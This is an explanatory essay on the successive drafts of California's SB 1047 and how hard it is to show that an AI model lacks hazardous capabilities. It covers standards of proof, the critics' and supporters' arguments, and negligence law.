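# Showing That an AI Model Lacks Hazardous Capabilities: Evidence, Vague Definitions and Compliance with Safety Law

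## What California's SB 1047 asked developers to show

An AI model has a hazardous capability if a person could use it in a way that enables a defined severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or disabling a power grid. Lawmakers who want to prevent such harms can ask the companies that train the most powerful models to show that a model has no hazardous capability, and attach extra duties to the model if the company cannot. State Senator Scott Wiener took that approach in California's Senate Bill 1047, which he introduced on February 7, 2024. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

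SB 1047's text still matters because Wiener and the legislature's committees rewrote its central requirement several times in under eight months, each time changing what a developer would have had to prove. Critics objected that no developer could meet the requirement, while supporters thought it asked only for reasonable evidence, and which side was right depends partly on which draft they were reading.

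### What it means to prove a negative

Proving a negative means showing that something does not exist or cannot happen. Many negatives are easy to prove. Anyone can show that a drawer holds no scissors by emptying it, because they can see the whole drawer and its contents don't change afterwards.

Neither condition holds for the claim that an AI model has no hazardous use. That claim means that no user will ever get the help needed to cause the harm from the model, whatever prompts they use and however someone has modified it. A single combination of user, prompts and modification that works would refute the claim, but others remain untried however many fail in testing. Testers can use only the skills and tools available at the time, whereas the claim also covers a more skilled user next year and a copy that someone has retrained or connected to new software.

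Testing alone cannot strictly prove that a model lacks hazardous capabilities, but laws rarely require strict proof. How hard a legal requirement is to meet depends on the burden of proof and the standard of proof, which people often confuse. The burden determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive, while the standard determines how strong the evidence must be.

The burden of proof and the standard of proof interact. Suppose that after testing, everyone agrees that a model has a hazardous capability with probability *q*, and that the law sets the standard of proof as a probability *s*. If the developer has the burden, the model passes only when 1 − *q* is at least *s*. If the state has the burden, it can stop the model only when *q* is at least *s*. When *s* is just above one half, it makes almost no difference who has the burden. When *s* is 95 percent, the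 burden decides every case in which *q* lies between 5 and 95 percent. A demand to prove a negative is therefore hardest to meet when the developer has the burden and the standard is close to certainty. SB 1047's drafters never put a number on their standard, but they adjusted both the burden and the standard.

It also matters whether the evidence shows that a model lacks the knowledge to help a would-be poisoner, or only that its developer has trained it to refuse and put filters around it. A model without the knowledge stays harmless whatever happens to its filters. Refusal training and filters block the capability but leave it in place, so a user may find a prompt that gets past the refusal, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its output) may be able to train the refusal away.

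### The first definition, part by part

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", mainly those whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It defined a hazardous capability as a covered model's capability "to be used to enable" any of four kinds of harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to a covered model. The word "enable" is broad enough to include a model that somebody could use to help cause the harm, even if the model would not cause it by itself.

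The first harm on the bill's list was mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones. The third was at least $500 million in damage caused by a model acting autonomously, through conduct that would break California's Penal Code if a human did it. The list also included other threats to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

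A developer could not have tested for most of this directly. The dollar figures measure damage in the world, so the developer would have had to estimate what an attacker could destroy with the model's help from evidence such as its success in breaking into a simulated network. The weapons clause had no figure, since the drafters did not define "mass casualties". Under the residual clause, the developer would also have had to rule out threats the bill did not name.

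The phrase "significantly more difficult" narrowed the definition. A model's ability to recite facts about poisons did not count if a library book would help a poisoner just as much, so a developer could use evidence about the alternatives as well as the model. On the natural reading, however, the comparison was with having no covered model at all, so a developer could not argue that a rival's covered model would have been equally helpful. The drafters did not specify how much more difficult "significantly" meant.

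Another paragraph widened the definition to include capabilities that "would not manifest but for fine tuning and posttraining modifications" by outside experts trying to bring them out. Post-training modifications included fine-tuning, which is additional training on new data, as well as giving the model tools or data, building it into other software, and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior". So refusing dangerous requests was not enough to show that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. The drafters set no limit on the experts' time or computing power. In effect, the developer had to answer for any model that a capable outsider could make from the one it had trained.

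### February to April: a determination, then an exemption

LegiScan, a legislative tracker, lists twelve versions of the bill between February 7 and September 3 in *Bill Texts* (2024). The February version required developers to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to conclude that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. The developer then had to certify the determination, with reasons and under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

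The developer therefore had the burden, but a company that could not make the determination could still train its model. It first had to meet certain duties, which included protecting the model against theft, having a means of shutting it down and writing a safety protocol. It then had to test the finished model and put reasonable safeguards in place before release. The protocol could provide assurance either that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm from such a capability, so a company could lawfully release a dangerous but well-guarded model. The bill prohibited training and release only if an "unreasonable risk" remained that someone would use the model to cause one of the listed harms.

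Excluding a possibility requires more than finding it unlikely, and nobody can say how far the word "reasonably" softened this standard. The bill also let a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model below the bill's threshold that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had a positive determination. The developer could then rely on a conclusion about a known model instead of searching endlessly for hazardous capabilities. But a model stronger than all its predecessors, the kind the bill was mainly for, could never have qualified this way.

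A company also could not rely on an unreasonable determination, meaning one that overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in the company's testing. A weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several official and expert bodies, had identified it by the time of release. An honest null result (a test in which the capability does not appear) obtained with the best known methods would therefore probably have stood, even if someone later found a new method that brought the capability out. The rule fell short of demanding certainty, though it appeared at the end of a long section.

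The spring amendments eased the consequences of a mistake without changing the standard. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 version, describes a new allowance for good-faith errors. A developer that wrongly made a positive determination would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

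The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall determine" to "may determine". A developer could now skip the determination before training and accept the full duties, although it still had to test the finished model. The burden came to resemble that of claiming any exemption, because the duties applied by default and a developer that wanted relief had to justify it. The phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility" did not change.

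### June: a lower standard, and the end of the exemption

The California Legislature's text of June 5, 2024 dropped that phrase. To get the exemption, a developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* noted the change at the time. Wiener had used "reasonable assurance" in February for the safety protocol, so the June draft brought the two standards into line. Reasonable assurance is well-founded confidence short of certainty, and the draft added a definition under which it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This ruled out reading the bill as requiring developers to prove outright that a model lacked a hazardous capability.

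The burden of proof stayed with the developer, so a company with inconclusive tests still got no exemption. Its assurance still had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications, but the drafters narrowed the range of those modifications. A copy that someone had fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original model's computing power no longer counted as a derivative of that model.

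Within two weeks, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to abolish the exemption in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on June 18. The committee found it confusing that developers should assess a model before it exists. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the arrangement a "perpetual catch-22" because developers must train a model to find out whether it qualifies but may not train it until they know. The Chamber overstated the problem, since a developer without the exemption could train a model under the full duties and then use test results to seek the exemption. But its complaint was sound for the exemption before training, when a developer had little evidence beyond the comparison with weaker models. The committee also argued that it made little sense to exempt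 some models above the computing threshold completely, since the whole bill was based on the presumption that such models were risky.

The committee's amendments gave every developer of a covered model the same duties, and no developer could avoid them by showing that a capability was absent. The committee also dropped the term "hazardous capability". Earlier drafts had defined "critical harm" only by referring to the harms listed under that term. The amended duties were based on the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote in a July summary that the safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

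The developer still had to establish a negative, but a different one. The earlier question was whether the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, whereas the new question was about risk, which can be small enough to accept. Safeguards could also count for more, because a good safeguard lowers the risk even though the capability remains.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also removed the words "significantly more difficult". It pointed out that, taken literally, they might excuse the maker of an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the maker could as easily have picked up a knife. The committee replaced them with an exclusion for harms from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere. It called this solution imperfect, partly because the information online might have come from another advanced model.

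The bill would have made a developer responsible for any copy of its model that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the training threshold for the original. Yet OpenAI had reported that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with the 13 trillion used to train GPT-4, according to a leaked and uncertain figure. The committee questioned whether a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the thresholds from 2027, but that would have helped only once someone knew how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

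### August and September: reasonable care, and the veto

In mid-August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, which requires the precautions a prudent person would take in the circumstances. Nathan Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and a developer cannot foresee every harm. Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury and limited most civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers now had to record their tests before release instead of specifying them before training, since testing often involves trying things and adjusting. The California Legislature's text of August 22, 2024 has the new wording throughout.

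Reasonable assurance concerns whether there are good grounds for confidence that the risk is acceptable, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. A developer who takes every sensible precaution can meet a duty of care even if the resulting evidence is inconclusive.

The Assembly passed the final bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text (2024), a developer had to assess before release whether its model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". It also had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. Four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive" in judging that care: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers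 of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

This moved much of the burden of proof to the state. Only the Attorney General could enforce these duties under the bill, by bringing a civil action, in which the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove the breach. If a developer's tests had found nothing and its model later turned out to be dangerous, the developer could have defended itself by showing that the tests were as thorough as a prudent developer's. One provision was stricter as written. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it did not mention the care the developer had taken. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanatory document on the August text, defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not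 find reasonable, which leaves the court to decide almost entirely for itself which risks are unreasonable.

By this point, the bill no longer clearly separated a model's capabilities from its safeguards. The developer's testing procedure now had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". It also had to cover the risks of post-training modifications, which were still defined to include the removal of safeguards. A developer could read the first requirement as permission to test the model as users would encounter it, and the second as an instruction to test it with its safeguards removed. The drafters did not say which reading prevailed when the results differed.

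The word "materially" also brought back the comparison with a world without the model. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether a malicious actor could have caused the harm without the developer's activities. This comparison is narrower than February's because it removes only that developer's model. Under this wording, a company might have argued that a rival's model would have served the attacker just as well.

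Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He then convened a working group to develop a policy framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). SB 53, which California adopted the following year, relies mainly on disclosure. No court has interpreted SB 1047, so it is still debatable what "reasonably exclude" or "reasonable care" would have required of a developer with a null result.

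## The view that absence cannot be shown

Many opponents of SB 1047 thought no change to its standard of proof could fix the bill, because they believed no developer could show that a model lacks a hazardous capability. These opponents included trade associations, a venture capital firm, think tanks and several of the best-known AI researchers. By August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) could also cite letters from academic AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford.

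The opponents usually raised several objections at once. They argued that a model has too many possible uses to test, that the early drafts required developers to judge a model before it existed, that other people can change a model after its developer has finished with it, and that the bill's key terms had no clear meaning. Some of these objections would defeat any duty to show that a capability is absent, while others would defeat only a duty to show it with certainty. Wiener and the legislature addressed several of them by amending the bill.

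### Too many uses to test

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that no developer can predict every possible use of its model. The trade association Chamber of Progress (2024) had told senators in March that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". A group of think tanks wrote in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

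Engineers can sometimes make up for missing tests by inspecting a design. Jess Miers, a law professor and former legal counsel at Chamber of Progress, argued in Techdirt's *SB 1047* that AI developers cannot rely on this, because so much about their models is a "black box". If nobody can determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, those abilities remain unknown for every use that testers have not tried.

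This reasoning is sound, but it rules out only certainty, because well-chosen tests can still make the absence of a capability more probable. The bill also required developers to consider a short list of catastrophes rather than every possible use, and the early drafts counted only help that an attacker would struggle to get otherwise. Jeremy Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared a model to a word processor or a calculator, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm. That is true, but a calculator would easily have passed the February test, because a bomb maker can do the same arithmetic in many other ways. The clause on other threats "of comparable severity" weakens this reply somewhat, because it left the list of catastrophes open.

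In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2024) argued that safety is a property of applications, and that lawmakers should regulate those rather than models. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng's point was that nobody knows how to build a motor that cannot cause harm, or how to tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. As evidence that models are no different, Ng pointed to jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Users regularly posted new ones for commercial models, and researchers at Anthropic had published one that was hard to defend against. Ng knew of no way to stop someone from fine-tuning the refusals out of a model with public weights.

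Ng's evidence is decisive when only refusals prevent a model from doing something dangerous. The model has the capability, so a claim that it doesn't would fail any standard of proof. But jailbreaks reveal only abilities that a model already has. If a model fails at a dangerous task even with its refusals removed, a jailbreak won't enable it to succeed. Ng's evidence is therefore a strong reason to distrust safeguards but only a weak reason to think that every model has hazardous capabilities.

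The objection came back after Wiener adopted the standard of reasonable care. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on August 23, asks whether releasing a model is ever reasonable if its developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility of a critical harm" through someone else's later acts. Under negligence law it ordinarily can be, which is why shops can sell kitchen knives. But the law usually expects more precaution as the possible harm grows, and the harms in the bill were enormous. Even a small remaining probability of mass casualties might have called for a great deal of precaution, and the drafters never indicated what probability would be low enough.

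### A judgment before training

In a March letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, CalChamber (2024) had already raised its "catch-22" complaint about the determination before training. Chamber of Progress also objected that month that a model's capabilities are not "truly knowable" before training.

Lowering the standard of proof does not answer this objection, because a developer cannot get a null result without a model to test. A developer could forecast a new model's abilities from the size of the training run, but that is a poor basis for even modest confidence that the model will lack a particular skill.

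Chamber of Progress' campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* said that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that it had no hazardous capability, overlooking the option of training under the full duties. Under that option, however, the California Legislature's February text required the developer to write down before training which specific tests and results would be enough to exclude a hazardous capability. The developer would have had to choose its evidence without knowing what kind of model it would be examining.

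The California Legislature answered nearly all of this criticism by removing the determination before training. The enrolled text still required a developer to describe a testing procedure in advance, but no longer required it to describe the results that would satisfy that procedure. CalChamber acknowledged in its floor alert that recent amendments had "touched on" the timing problem. Some critics still attacked the older version of the bill. On August 9, CalChamber was still describing the determination as a requirement, and Miers did the same in Techdirt after the bill had reached the governor's desk.

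### What other people add

CalChamber gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the original developer had left out. It compared the developer to an engine maker who has to guarantee that nobody will ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around the engine. Chamber of Progress quoted Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation on its campaign page. He wrote that open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model".

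In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) worked out what this would mean for open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Howard pointed out that weights are only a list of numbers until someone builds them into a working system. Safeguards such as monitoring inputs and outputs belong to that system. Anyone who downloads the weights can build a different system without the safeguards, and can also retrain the model cheaply. Howard concluded that developers can't release weights at all if they must first show that the model is safe.

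Howard's example of how little retraining it takes to change a model was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that repeated the Chinese government's position when asked about Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs. Other developers fine-tuned it into a model called Dolphin, which answered both questions quite differently. The fine-tuning took about 0.03 percent as long as training the original. The June draft kept the original developer responsible up to a limit of 25 percent, roughly 800 times that figure.

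The example shows that a little fine-tuning can undo what a developer has trained a model to say. But the original model was probably trained on competing accounts of Taiwan and Xinjiang, so the fine-tuning may only have changed which account it gave. Training a model to design a pathogen when it lacks that ability could take far more work. Howard's conclusion therefore holds, at any standard of proof, for a model that has dangerous knowledge but has been trained to refuse to share it. A company that keeps the weights private can at least watch for misuse and cut off users, which it can't do if it publishes them.

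The conclusion does not follow for a model that stays too weak to be hazardous even after fine-tuning. Its developer can check this by fine-tuning copies of the model and testing them. The bill's supporters wrote on their campaign site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could release a covered model openly if its tests gave reasonable grounds to think that it lacked the listed capabilities. But testers have to anticipate what strangers will do to the model for years after release, with data and methods that may not exist yet, so the range of untested uses is especially wide for open weights.

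The comparisons with motors and engines assume that the developer supplies something ordinary. A motor is an easily replaced part of a guided bomb, so it would be strange to hold the motor's maker responsible for the explosion. If a model supplies expertise that an attacker lacks and can't get elsewhere, its developer is more like the supplier of a rare and dangerous ingredient. The developer's responsibility should depend on how much the model contributes to the attack.

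The California Legislature's August amendments moved the bill toward that question. They excluded harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. In CalChamber's example, a court would have had to ask how much of the danger came from the weapons data and how much from the model. The comparison to an automatically liable engine maker therefore described the amended bill poorly.

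The final text was less clear about cheap fine-tuning. Its definition of a derivative, read literally, included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded modifications like Dolphin. But developers still had to assess the risks of post-training modifications, and the text defined those to include fine-tuning at any cost.

Open-source developers also worried about the duty to be able to shut a model down. Li feared that this "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on models that someone might later delete. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, told Wiener on August 2 that the duty reached covered models outside the developer's control. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Li that the duty did not apply to open-source models once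 they had left the original developer's control. The enrolled text limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controls.

### Terms without a measure

CalChamber asked in March at what point a model would "come close" to having a hazardous capability, and what counted as a reasonable margin for safety. In August Andreessen Horowitz complained that the drafters had explained "reasonable assurance" only by saying it did not mean certainty, and that the industry had no standard measures of AI safety to use instead. Miers made a similar complaint about "reasonable care" in Techdirt.

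All these phrases concern how much evidence or caution is enough. Courts regularly interpret such phrases, and "reasonable care" has a long history in negligence law. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that litigation could eventually give the bill's terms a meaning, but objected to the uncertainty until then.

The vague terms "significantly more difficult" and "comparable severity" are a bigger problem because they determine what the developer has to find out. Lowering the standard of proof does not help if nobody knows which fact must be proved, so this objection holds against any standard.

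The drafters used the phrase "comparable severity" without giving a way to weigh mass casualties against $500 million in damage, or to rank a different kind of harm, such as the theft of a whole country's medical records. They kept the phrase in the final bill, adding only that the other harms must be "grave".

Critics sometimes read the vague definitions more broadly than the text allowed. CalChamber wrote in August that critical harms included automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends deceptive messages to steal passwords. The final clause on cyberattacks covered only attacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and only if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. An ordinary phishing campaign could have qualified only if it counted as a grave harm of comparable severity.

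Chamber of Progress quoted a harder case from Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center. Ball imagined a skilled hacker with poor English who writes all the malicious code for an attack on a wastewater plant, but has a chatbot write the email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. Under the February definition, a developer could not rule out that this counted as enabling the attack. The final wording makes that reading much less likely because it refers to precise instructions for a cyberattack, which such an email would probably not contain.

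### A coding model that finds a flaw

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Guide to SB 1047* worried that, because so much software is insecure, any reasonably competent coding model could help someone do more than $500 million in damage. The bill might then have made such models "essentially illegal" if users could jailbreak them, even if they did more good than harm.

Suppose a coding model can find an unknown flaw in the software that controls a city's water pumps, and its developer has perfect measurements of how much the model helps.

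| Help available to an expert attacker | Days needed to find the flaw |
|---|---|
| No AI | 40 |
| A model too small for the bill to cover | 20 |
| A rival's covered model | 6 |
| The developer's own model | 5 |

The February definition compared having the model with having no covered model at all, and the search takes four times as long without one. The August wording allowed a narrower comparison, in which the attacker switches to the rival's model and loses one day. The effect is therefore large or trivial depending on the baseline. Even with the baseline settled, the drafters did not specify whether a search that takes four times as long is "significantly" more difficult.

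After finding a flaw, the attacker still has to write code that exploits it, get into the utility's network and do serious harm before anyone intervenes. If those steps take 200 days with or without the model, the whole attack takes 205 days with it and 220 days without any covered model, a saving of about 7 percent. This saving is a better measure than the fourfold gain in the search because the definition concerned the difficulty of causing the harm. But a model that can find flaws may well be able to exploit them too, so the developer would have to measure every step.

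The answer also depends on the attacker. A novice who might never find the flaw alone might find it in a month with the model's help, and that difference cannot be expressed as a ratio of days. The drafters did not specify whether to judge difficulty for a novice, an expert or a hostile government. The definition also did not count defensive uses in the model's favor, although the utility's engineers could use the same model to find and repair the flaw.

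Replacing "significantly more difficult" with an exclusion for publicly accessible information would not have helped this developer, because a flaw that nobody has found is not public. The original phrase is clear only in extreme cases. A model has no hazardous capability of this kind if it finds nothing beyond what free scanning tools find, and it has one if it can guide a novice through an entire $500 million attack. For a model in between, the developer could know every figure in the table and still not know whether the model's capability was hazardous under the law.

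## The view that the law asks only for reasonable evidence

Supporters of SB 1047 could accept that nobody can prove a model harmless, because on their reading no draft of the bill required proof. A developer could have relied on a null result whenever a careful, well-informed person would have, much as doctors rely on tests that occasionally miss a disease.

### Who wrote "prove" and "guarantee"

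The most direct defense of this reading is *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which Brookings published two days before the veto. An earlier version of the bill required reasonable assurance, which by the bill's own definition did not mean certainty. Opponents had claimed that developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that "every possible use" of a model would not cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called this "virtually impossible" in a letter that appeared while the bill still required reasonable assurance. Brookings agreed that it was virtually impossible, since testers struggle to bring out everything a frontier model can do and the industry is still working out how. But it thought that the misreading had probably helped to remove the reasonable assurance standard from the bill.

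Every version of the standard contained some form of the word "reasonable". Developers first had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, then to provide "reasonable assurance" that there was none, and finally to take "reasonable care". But some of the critics' language came from the bill, which used "certify" until August. Until June it also used "exclude the possibility", which is much closer to proof than the standard that Brookings defended, so critics who wrote in the spring had better grounds than those who wrote in August. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which called the bill's requirements "not onerous", wrote that a developer was "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of its model through a large amount of fine-tuning.

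The bill's author used null results in the way this reading suggests. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) defended the computing threshold by saying that it excluded models that "we know, based on current evidence" could not cause a critical harm. Testers had already looked for highly hazardous capabilities in the models then on the market. People use "know" in the same way about bridges and medicines, though a philosopher might object.

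But such knowledge can quickly go out of date. Six weeks later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren of reports that the most advanced models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability" in building biological weapons. The two letters are consistent, because a null result for one model is only weak evidence about its successor.

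### What a court would have examined

Under reasonable assurance, a court would have looked mainly at the evidence, asking whether the test results justified confidence that the model lacked the capability, with some margin for safety. The court would have had plenty to examine under the California Legislature's June 5 text. A developer under the full duties had to name in advance the tests and results that would be enough, and explain how outside experts would modify the model to bring out its abilities. A developer claiming the exemption before training had to "incorporate" official guidance and industry best practices, including the testing procedures of companies with comparable models.

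Under a reasonable care standard, the court would have looked at how the company had behaved. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that this standard weighs the costs of a precaution against its benefits, and that judges and juries decide what it requires in each case after hearing expert witnesses. The California Legislature's enrolled text would have directed them to look at the company's safety protocol and its investigation of the risks. It would have required the company only to "consider" best practices and official guidance, a weaker duty than the June version's "incorporate".

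Suppose a company tests whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen and finds that it can't. A court would probably ask whether the testers first removed the model's refusals, whether they tried fine-tuning it and giving it tools, how long they kept trying, and whether rival companies did more. If researchers had already published a method that would have exposed the capability, the company would have to explain why it didn't use that method. An ambiguous result that nobody followed up would count against the company.

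The state would have had good material for such questions. Besides keeping test records, the company would have had to commission an independent audit every year from 2026 and send the Attorney General an annual statement signed by a senior officer. The statement would have had to assess the risk that the company's protocol was insufficient, so reporting that the model had passed would not have been enough.

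Supporters added that none of this was new, because negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care. Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability is limited in practice, since contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is a fair point about businesses whose software fails, but it matters less for the harms in the bill, because victims of a chemical attack would be physically injured and most would have no contract with the developer.

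But the bill added specific duties to keep records, publish a protocol and hire auditors. Mowshowitz accepted that these duties would make it easier for victims to find out whether a company had been careless, and he saw that as one of the bill's main benefits.

### What the perjury clause reached

Until August, California's AI regulation bill required developers to submit certain certifications under penalty of perjury. The startup accelerator Y Combinator organized a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. If that had been true, the low standard of proof would not have reassured developers much, because they could have gone to prison for an honest mistake about a model.

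That claim was false. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, which excludes good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model's performance. Brookings cited California's rule that the defendant must have willfully stated something they knew was false, and added that prosecutors rarely bring the charge because intent is so hard to prove. An officer would have committed perjury by certifying tests that never took place or hiding a result that showed the model was dangerous, but not by accurately reporting the tests of a model that someone later used to help kill thousands of people.

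Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful objection. It largely accepted Wiener's account of perjury, but noted that officers would be swearing to matters with no exact answer, such as the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause. Officers might fear prosecution for leaving out a terrible but improbable risk, so their lawyers would advise them to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certifications less informative. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount.

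Officers were unlikely to be convicted, because leaving out a risk that seems negligible is not lying. The prediction about lawyers is more plausible, since fear of prosecution can change what people write even if nobody is prosecuted.

The form of the statement also matters. Under Section 125 of California's Penal Code, an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true is equivalent to a statement the speaker knows to be false. Swearing flatly that a model had no hazardous capability would therefore have been unwise, because nobody can observe that a capability is absent. An officer can know what the company did to look for one, so it would have been much safer to swear that the company had run certain tests, obtained certain results and drawn a conclusion from them. The June draft asked for something close to this, because the certification for an exemption had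 to specify the "basis" for the developer's determination.

Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, leaving ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings doubted the change would make much practical difference.

### When a few companies set the standard

A court can judge a driver against millions of other drivers, but only a handful of companies train models large enough for SB 1047 to have covered. The enrolled text directed courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of this small group. If every company in it ran the same superficial tests, each could have cited the others' tests in its defense. Mowshowitz listed the concern that common practice might itself be reckless among the worries of people who thought the bill too weak.

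The comparison would not have settled the case, since the bill made it "relevant but not conclusive". Negligence law generally treats custom the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company liable after barges sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court thought the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them.

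But those radios were already on sale. A court can blame an industry for ignoring a better method only if one exists, and there may not yet be one for some hazardous capabilities. Lofgren had objected that the standards the bill referred to "do not yet exist". Wiener replied that companies had made safety commitments in Seoul and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had recently issued draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. He argued that the bill could keep up with the field by referring to NIST's standards and industry best practices, and that legislators would never pass any law if they waited for complete clarity.

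This is a good argument for passing a law before testing methods are mature. It is less helpful to a company that has to comply in the first year, with only draft guidance to consult. As official guidance improved, courts could have judged companies against it rather than against each other's practices.

Until then, courts could have reached opposite conclusions from the same weak tests. One court might have decided that the company met its duty because it did everything anyone knew how to do, even though it had very little evidence that the model was safe. Another might have decided that a prudent company, knowing how weak its tests were, would not have trusted a null result and would have added safeguards or delayed the release. The second approach is better suited to harms on this scale, and the enrolled text did not rule it out.

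Mowshowitz also took the stricter line. He argued that a company that cannot take reasonable care with a product that might cause a catastrophe should solve that problem before releasing it. He thought companies should test their models on the assumption that some users will jailbreak them. The position is consistent, but it means the "reasonable" standard would have effectively banned some models until somebody invented better tests or safeguards.

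Open-weight models are the most likely example. Brookings acknowledged that the bill would hinder their release if a jury found it careless to release dangerous capabilities without restrictions. It noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The developer's best defense in court would have been that the model lacked the dangerous capability, so much of the case would have depended on how far the court trusted a null result.

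### An honest test that misses something

Suppose the company with the pathogen test acts in good faith throughout and releases its model. Eight months later, an attacker connects the model to a new software tool and gets the help that the testers could not get.

The June draft's allowance for good-faith errors would not have helped, because it covered only exemptions claimed before training, and the deadline for reporting an error would have passed. The enrolled text had no such allowance. Good faith is not enough under a standard of reasonable care, because the court compares the company with a prudent developer, and a company can sincerely believe in a sloppy test. The company's best defense would have been that its tests were rigorous and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the new tool would do. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes existing negligence law in similar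 terms, as liability for "foreseeable harms". The defense would have been much weaker if other researchers had already shown that similar tools greatly improved such models.

The company's past care would not have protected it indefinitely. The bill required it to reevaluate its model's capabilities and safeguards every year and prohibited it from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Once the company learned what the new tool could do, it could not have relied on its old tests to keep offering the model unchanged.

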